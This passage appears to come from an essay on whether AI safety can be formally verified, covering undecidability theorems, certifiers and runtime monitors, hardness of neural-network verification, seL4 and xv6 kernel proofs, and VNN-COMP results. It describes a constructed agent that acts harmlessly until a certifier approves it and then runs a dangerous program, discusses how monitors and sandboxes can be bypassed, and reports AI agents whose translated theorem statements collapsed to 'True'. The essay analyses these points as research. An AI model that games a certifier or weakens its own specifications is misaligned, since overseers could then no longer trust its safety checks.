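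If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids some text. We can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that text, which it eventually will, and then see whether the guard blocks it. This procedure decides the policy. If no program can decide the policy, every guard is therefore wrong about infinitely many texts. (If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of the exceptions would fix it.)

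This result depends on the requirement that permitted outputs get through, which Vassilev's theorem lacks. Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. It passes the permitted texts on a long finite list that covers nearly all the probability, and blocks everything else. But no general procedure can draw up such lists for an undecidable policy.

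The theorem also needs an exactly defined policy, which "do not help anyone build a weapon" is not.

### When compliance concerns unlimited future behaviour

Some policies, such as "this agent never deletes the database", cover everything a system will ever do. Kang and Kim explain why these are hard to verify by comparing two claims about a program. One working exploit is enough to show that the program has an exploit, but no finite list of passed tests can show that it has none, because that claim covers every possible input. A proof can show it, and people can find one for many programs, but no sound theory can prove every true claim of this kind.

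The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. For any program M, we can build an agent that first runs M, without touching the database, and deletes the database if M ever stops. The agent is safe exactly when M runs forever. If a sound theory could prove the safety of every safe agent, we could search its proofs to identify every program that runs forever. We can identify programs that stop by running them, so the two searches together would determine whether any given program stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result.

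*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) constructs an agent that a given certifier misses. The agent contains a copy of the certifier and a description of itself. At each step, it runs the certifier on itself for slightly longer than at the previous step. The agent makes a harmless request as long as the certifier hasn't approved it, but runs a dangerous program if the certifier ever does.

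A sound certifier can never approve this agent, because approval would make the agent dangerous. The agent therefore goes on making harmless requests forever, so it is safe even though the certifier can't certify it.

This agent doesn't have to be very complex, since it consists of the certifier plus a fixed amount of extra code. The same certifier may well approve an agent that carries a trillion random bits it never uses. Complexity is therefore the wrong quantity for Hasan's threshold. The missed agent is hard to certify because its behaviour depends on the certifier's verdict.

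The argument also proves that the agent is safe, provided the certifier is sound. A second certifier that takes the first one's soundness as an axiom can therefore approve the agent, but the same construction then produces another agent that the second certifier fails to approve. Developers are unlikely to build such an agent by accident, and the result doesn't show that a useful agent has to resemble it.

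Designers can also avoid some of these questions by asking an easier one. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that watches a program as it runs and stops it just before any action on a list of harmful ones. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever take such an action, but the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. It prevents every listed action and never stops a program that wasn't about to take one.

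The guarantee assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time, and that someone can list the harmful actions in advance. But whether sending an email is harmful, for example, can depend on its text. The monitor then has to check the text before the email is sent, and for an undecidable policy it can do this no better than a guard can.

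## Undecidability, finite networks and the length of the shortest proof

The agent that deletes a database if some other program ever stops is an instance of a general result that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page, which is easy to decide.

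The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program M ever stops. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input and outputs nothing has the property, and let Q be a program that lacks it. (If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument works with a Q that has it.) We can then build a program that first runs M and, if M stops, does whatever Q would do with the input. This new program has the property if M runs forever, because it then behaves like the silent program, and lacks it if M stops, because it then behaves like Q. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore determine whether any given M stops, which Turing proved impossible.

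Rice's theorem concerns verifiers that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, least of all one written to be provable. Whether a single program has a given property is always decidable, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is an algorithm that gives the right answer. We may not know which one is right without a proof.

### The argument that general AI is unverifiable

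In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain argues for a much stronger conclusion, that no AI system can be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. His definition of full generality includes a system's ability to rewrite itself without restriction.

He first considers a system that doesn't change. If it can receive infinitely many inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for checking it, and Gödel's theorem means that any theory we might use will miss some truths. One might hope to avoid both problems by considering only finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (A finite structure is a finite set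 of objects with some relations among them, such as a set of computers and the connections between them.)

Trakhtenbrot's proof also uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a run of M, from start to halt, as a grid of moments and memory cells. A finite grid fits this description exactly when M stops, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If we could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures, we could recognise every program that runs forever.

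Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as hardware configurations of any finite size and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. A developer needs a guarantee only for machines that somebody could build, and there are finitely many of those if we cap their memory. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure, but objects that the search may be infeasible, as it is for chess, which has about 10^44 positions. That difficulty is serious, but it concerns the amount of computation required, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not address.

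### Systems that modify themselves

For systems that change, Gumbau Mezquita assumes a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. He concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be.

His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input. Its successor gives the same result on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "the successor will be unsafe" is right. The only undecidable part is whether the original program was safe, which the conclusion assumes we know.

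The conclusion does hold under some other rules. Suppose the successor runs its predecessor on some fixed input and deletes a database if that run stops. Then no algorithm can decide, for every currently safe program, whether its successor will be safe. But developers can choose the rule, and they could let a system adopt a new version only if a proof checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the checker is sound and the system cannot tamper with it, every later version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem does not apply to such restricted rules, but points out that the system must then give up safe improvements for which it has no proof.

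He also argues that adding more supervisors doesn't help, since any system able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. A weaker verifier, he says, can observe only finitely many inputs, and some system will behave well on only those inputs. This is a fair criticism of testing but not of a verifier that reads the code, and a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

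### Models that always stop

Because Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI from a small set of components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many models guaranteed to have them.

Melo and colleagues also want models that always stop. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers does so automatically. A language model might produce tokens forever, so developers cap the number. Running the model in a loop as an agent removes the guarantee unless the loop has a cap too. If a model always stops, a filter can check each answer and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. They acknowledge that somebody still has to define "unacceptable", and that a model that always stops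 may still be misaligned.

They go too far when they say that guaranteed stopping makes a model's other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs something harmful if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it is safe only if M runs forever, so no algorithm can decide its safety for every M. The number of possible inputs must also be finite. It is in their main example, where the network takes L-bit inputs and one can check all 2^L of them.

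For language models that number is enormous, even with a context far shorter than Kimi K3's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, the number of full-length prompts is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) quotes estimates of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe and 10^61 Planck times (a tiny unit of time used in physics) since the Big Bang. If every atom had checked one prompt in every Planck time, together they would have checked about 10^141 prompts by now. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, which is enough to check every prompt of up to four tokens.

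Exhaustive checking is therefore possible only in principle. But a proof can cover many inputs together, as the zlib proof does, so we need to know how long the shortest proof is.

### Why exact verification is hard

Most theorems on this question concern networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

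The verification problem is to decide whether any input from a given region leads to a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that this problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired mistakes in the proof.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time are polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

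Verification is in NP because a short certificate can show that a network has a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange's certificate lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. Fixing this pattern makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether any input fits the pattern and produces the forbidden output. The input itself could also serve as the certificate, but that requires showing that its numbers don't need too many digits, which the 2017 proof did not do.

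To show that the problem is NP-complete, they translate logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a formula comes out true, for example

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, and each bracket becomes a small piece of network that computes

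1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

This equals 1 if at least one of x, y and z is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results, so here its output is 3 exactly when the formula is true.

The inputs could also be fractions, and setting every input to one half would satisfy any formula of this kind. The network therefore needs another piece to detect fractions. The one in the 2017 proof let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

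ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. Anyone who can decide whether the network can output 3 while all these detectors output 0 can therefore solve the puzzle.

The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is NP-complete for networks with only four units per layer. Even estimating such a network's worst output to within a small error is NP-hard.

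They also study networks whose output is repeatedly fed back in as input, as in an agent's loop. Without a cap on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable. Their construction stores a computer's whole memory in the digits of a few numbers, so it requires unlimited precision. A real machine rounds its numbers and has finitely many states, which makes the problem decidable, although there may be far too many states to search.

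### From hard problems to long proofs

Certifying a network means proving that no input produces a forbidden output. The question "Is this network safe?" is in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Here, that proof is an input that produces a forbidden output. The question is also coNP-complete, which means that every problem in coNP can be efficiently translated into it.

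Suppose that a sound proof system has a polynomial-time checker and that, for some fixed k, every true claim of safety about a network of size n has a proof no longer than n^k. Those proofs would be short certificates that a network is safe, which would put the safety problem in NP. Since every problem in coNP translates into this one, all of coNP would be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that all of NP would also be in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

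Therefore, unless NP = coNP, every sound proof system with an efficient checker leaves some true claims about networks without a proof of polynomial length. Adding axioms doesn't change this, because the same limit applies to the enlarged system. The limit affects claims that are decidable and provable, which Chaitin's and Rice's theorems don't address.

Most experts believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P, so if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, this doesn't by itself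 settle P versus NP. Santhanam and Tzameret's *A Diagonalization-Based Approach to Lower Bounds in Proof Complexity* had shown that certain formulas lack polynomial-size proofs in one algebraic proof system exactly if VP ≠ VNP. We now know that they lack such proofs, but only for that system.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which "attention heads" move information between tokens. Each head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others to set how much weight each of those tokens gets. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that finding the worst-case output of a single head is already NP-hard with two tokens if the query and a key can both vary within a range. If the query is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for several common kinds of range.

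For whole transformers, the difficulty depends on whether the text's length is limited. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies idealised transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. Whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable if the text can have any length. If the text has a maximum length, and that length counts as part of the problem's size, the problem is NP-complete. As before, this means that unless NP = coNP, some of these transformers accept no text within the limit, but no short proof shows this.

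In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture, for transformers with fixed precision and texts of any length. A transformer of size polynomial in n can count so high that the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. Deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory, and some of those problems are known to lie outside NP. So some true claims of the form "this transformer accepts no text" have no polynomial-length proof, even if NP = coNP.

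This limit is less relevant to deployed models than it sounds. The attention heads in Bergsträßer and colleagues' model pick out a single token, whereas those in most language models blend many. Deployed models also have a maximum context length. The proof relies on transformers that contain enormous counters, so Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't contain them and may be easier to verify.

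### What this implies for trained networks

The NP-completeness proofs use networks designed to encode logic puzzles, so they don't show whether training ever produces networks whose safety is this hard to prove. Bournez and colleagues note that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns, but practical verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of them at once.

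The theorems also describe how proof length grows with network size, so they give no minimum proof length for any particular network. Even if NP ≠ coNP, the shortest proof that Kimi K3 meets some exact safety specification might be ten pages long, or it might contain more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

The hardness theorems concern the network that is hardest to verify. Yao argues that we should plan for the worst case anyway, because a capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This confuses the worst network with the worst input. Searching for dangerous inputs doesn't make the AI's own network harder to verify, and a proof of safety already covers any input the search could find. Yao's argument is stronger if an adversary can choose the weights, because cryptographic constructions can hide properties of a network from efficient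 inspection.

We can't assume that a trained network has a short safety proof just because nobody tried to prevent one. Its safety might depend on millions of small facts about its weights, with no simpler explanation. Some researchers conjecture that sufficiently striking properties always have short explanations, but nobody has proved this.

Developers can choose which network to use, an advantage the theorems leave out. If they can't find a proof for one network, they can change its design or train another, so a verifier that returns "unknown" for most networks is still useful if it can certify one that does the job. Nobody knows whether a network as capable as today's largest language models could have a short proof of the properties people care about.

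## The seL4 kernel: a proof many times longer than the program

Nobody knows how long a safety proof for a large neural network would be, but we do know the length of some proofs about ordinary software. The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware and divides memory and processor time among all other programs, so a bug in it can compromise the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only a kernel's most basic jobs and leaves others, such as running the file system, to ordinary programs.

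According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that finished the first proof in 2009, seL4 then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, so the ratio of proof to code was

200,000 / 7,500 ≈ 27.

Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest into tools and libraries.

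seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof. With about 10,000 lines of verified code, that is 130 to 1. The proofs now cover more properties and more types of processor, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that the original theorem has become harder to prove.

### How refinement works

The central theorem is that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how. For example, a specification might allow the kernel to pick any thread (a running program or part of one) from the set waiting for the processor. The C code might keep those threads in a linked list and always pick the first.

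To prove refinement, we define a relation R between the states of the specification and the states of the code. In this example, R(a, c) holds if the list in state c is well formed and contains exactly the threads in the set in state a. We then prove that the two starting states are related, and that every step c → c′ of the code preserves the relation:

if R(a, c) and c → c′, then a → a′ and R(a′, c′) for some a′.

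By induction, every run of the code, however long, has a matching run of the specification. So if we prove that no run of the specification gives a thread another thread's memory, no run of the code does either, and that proof doesn't require looking at the C.

Much of the proof's length comes from invariants, which are facts that every operation relies on and must preserve. For example, if no pointer in a list may lead to freed memory, a line of C that changes one pointer can require an argument about every pointer in the list.

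The seL4 project has extended the proof above the specification to show that the kernel stops applications from changing data without authorisation (integrity), from interfering with each other's use of resources (availability) and from learning each other's information without authorisation (confidentiality). It has also extended the proof below the C code, with automated tools that prove the compiled machine code implements the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Not every version of the kernel has all these proofs.

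### Protecting programs that nobody has verified

A program running on seL4 can normally affect other programs only through memory it can access or by calling the kernel. The kernel controls both by setting up the hardware's memory protection and by carrying out a call only if the program holds a capability, an unforgeable token that permits specific uses of a specific object. The integrity theorem holds whatever instructions the program runs, so the same proof applies whether the isolated program is a short script or a trillion-parameter model.

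This lets us avoid some undecidable questions. No algorithm can determine for every agent whether it will ever delete a database. But if an agent has no capability that lets it write to the database, and no other program will do so on its behalf, we know without analysing the agent that it won't delete the database.

The guarantee is only as good as the decision about which capabilities each program is given. An agent that maintains the database needs write access, and the kernel will then allow disastrous changes as well as useful ones. Isolation also doesn't restrict what a program sends through the channels it is allowed to use, so a chatbot that is allowed to send text to a user can send instructions for building a weapon.

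Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, along with a sandbox that can run any unverified program. Their theorem guarantees that the sandboxed program cannot corrupt the kernel and can modify files only through those its parent program had already opened for it. The theorem does not cover what appears on the console from the time the sandboxed program starts until the machine restarts, because the program may print anything.

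### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project takes on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still pass a secret to another by varying how long its operations take.

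The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or well behaved, since such a device could overwrite the kernel. Large AI models run on graphics chips and similar accelerators, which normally access memory directly. For the proofs to hold on such a machine, someone would also have to verify the accelerators' drivers.

A less obvious item on the list arises because the kernel controls the tables that translate memory addresses, and its own memory accesses depend on those tables. The developers wrote down the conditions under which this causes no trouble and proved that the kernel meets them. But they acknowledge that no proof checker can confirm that they thought of every condition.

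### Where verified systems fail

The seL4 project has reported no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. In the same period, it has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers.

That is the project's own count, but outsiders have found much the same in other verified software. In a study published in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave as the C source allows. In a passage that the seL4 project quotes, Yang and colleagues write that the latest CompCert was the only compiler they tested that they never caught compiling a program incorrectly, despite spending six years of processor time on it. They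 did find bugs in CompCert's front end, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* notes, but that part had no proof.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about files or the network. The rest were in specifications and verification tools.

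These studies are good evidence that proofs work where they apply. Attackers can also learn from them where to look, and AI makes that search easy. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while using GPT-5.6. Lean can save time by running a compiled program and accepting its result as an axiom. For one text operation, the compiled program and Lean's logical definition gave different results, so it was possible to derive a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

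### AI has made long proofs cheap

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave the example of a theorem from the seL4 project that experts prove in three steps but language models could not prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich published their proof of xv6 six months later. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, or about 240 for every line of the kernel. They and their AI agents took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof covers several applications, as well as the boot code, the assembly code and devices with direct memory access, which seL4's proofs leave as assumptions. It doesn't establish confidentiality, or that the system ever produces any output. Because Rocq checks the proof,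 they didn't have to read it and had less reason to keep it short.

The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V processor model, which is part of the trusted base.

Other projects report similar speeds. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one expert directing AI agents translated the current version, with some 149,000 lines of Rocq, into Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction, but the agents had a finished proof to work from. *SafeJIT* (2026) is a better test of new work. Its agents, guided by one researcher, took four weeks to write both an engine that compiles programs while they run and the proof of its machine code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a safety checker in the programming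 language Move took 27 days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it.

The longest of these proofs concerns the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean about the compiled code, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the verification took four weeks. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, the system proved that each buggy version was insecure. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a longer AI-written proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, at roughly 17 million lines.

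### Specifications are still expensive

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying that most of their effort went into specifications. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines. That is only 0.4 percent of the length of the proof, but people have to judge whether those lines are right.

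AI agents can get specifications badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues first audited their translation of CompCert, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove. Lean had accepted the files without errors. The auditors caught the problem by comparing the statements with the Rocq originals, but a new program has no original specification to compare with.

Specifications take little work to write when the same one suits almost every program. One such specification is that the program never crashes, though a program that meets it can still return wrong answers. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries never crash, given certain assumptions and limits on the input. Claude derived the specifications from the libraries' existing automated tests,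 according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

### Code has a structure that weights may lack

Programmers no longer have to design their code for verification. Nobody designed xv6 for it, and *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents proving theorems about cryptographic code in the form its programmers wrote it. The structure of such code still helps, because its programmers divided it into functions with known purposes and relied on invariants, even if they never wrote them down. A proof can follow the same divisions and state the same invariants.

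Nobody chose a neural network's weights with invariants in mind, so proofs that take less work will help less with networks than we would expect from the figures for software. Length alone may not be the obstacle. At seL4's original ratio of 27 to 1, a proof about Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would be about 38 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. But the seL4 team could specify what each kernel operation should do, and nobody can do that for most parts of a large network.

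## Neural network verifiers, from aircraft collision avoidance to image models

Nobody can specify what most parts of a large network should do, but some small networks have a job simple enough to specify. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table was over two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together fit into three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on a prototype of these networks.

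Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

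Engineers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover them all. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two sets of situations with an aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about eight hours for one set and three and a half for the other. A proof about distant, slower aircraft took nearly 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. The verifier also found an input on which a network's advice differed from the original table's, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations.

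One of the specifications was questionable. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated it. According to Katz and colleagues, these violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

The proofs were long for such small networks. For the property that took 110 hours, the verifier had to distinguish about 1.5 million cases, or about 37,000 per network. A written proof covering every case for one network would be longer than the list of that network's parameters, although the property can be stated in one sentence.

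### Bounds and branches

Most verifiers now start by calculating bounds. Given a range for each input, they work out a range for every unit in the first layer, use those ranges to bound the second layer, and continue to the output. If the output's range contains no forbidden values, the property holds for every input within the given ranges.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the method and its main weakness. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

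a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

Suppose we want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound is y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove this. The output y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property. After we split on one unit, the other needed no split. Katz and colleagues often observed the same in the ACAS Xu networks, where they needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

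A better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary here. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the unit's output never rises above a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For our two units, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This bound is tighter than the one from the ranges because the lines express the limits on a and b in terms of the same x.

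In a deep network, even the lines leave gaps, which tend to grow from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, and if these are too loose, they pick a unit that could still be on or off, treat the two cases separately and calculate tighter bounds for each. They continue until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. For a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, splitting the range of an input can work better. At worst, the number of cases grows exponentially.

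The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that approximate bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. It also describes a theoretical result that for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and for which even simple ranges give good bounds, although constructing it probably takes exponential effort. The reverse is much easier. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

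### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

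Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved just under 80 percent.

Branching accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that calculates bounds but never branches, proved only 544 properties. The three best tools also solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within a 116-second limit.

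The overall share flatters the field somewhat, since almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91 percent. Its results on some of the benchmarks, from the tables of Ladner and colleagues, show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
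| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGG-16 has far more than the few million parameters that Dolcetti and colleagues give as the upper end for this competition, though Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times larger than VGG-16. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, which can leave most of the network's units in the same state. The people who propose benchmarks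 also choose the instances, and often remove those that are too easy, so the percentage of competition instances a tool solves doesn't measure the share of practical problems it would solve.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate had 955 of these, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods would miss them.

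These counts are probably too low. For most instances nobody knows the right answer, so a false "verified" comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. This makes one of the most impressive results hard to interpret. The tool ACT returned "verified" on all 200 vision transformer instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at these instances, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed the instances with counterexamples that were easy to find. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

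Rounding causes problems here too. In 2025 the organisers saw counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. For 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, because the program that checks the counterexamples also rounds its numbers.

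When one of these tools returns "verified", it usually provides no proof that anyone else could check. Users must then trust the whole verifier, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's soundness isn't guaranteed because of rounding. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs for such answers, as proof assistants like Lean already do. These proofs could become very long, since there are tens of thousands of cases even for a network as small as those of ACAS Xu.

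### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than older image networks because an attention head multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies unknown values by fixed weights. Suppose a query q and a key k each lie between −1 and 1. Their product also lies between −1 and 1, but if q and k are equal, it can't be negative. A verifier that doesn't track how q and k are related gets a looser bound, and the next layer makes it looser still.

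The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers with three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They sort small photographs into ten classes and get about 60 percent right. Verifiers try to prove that a photograph's label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to one step out of 255.

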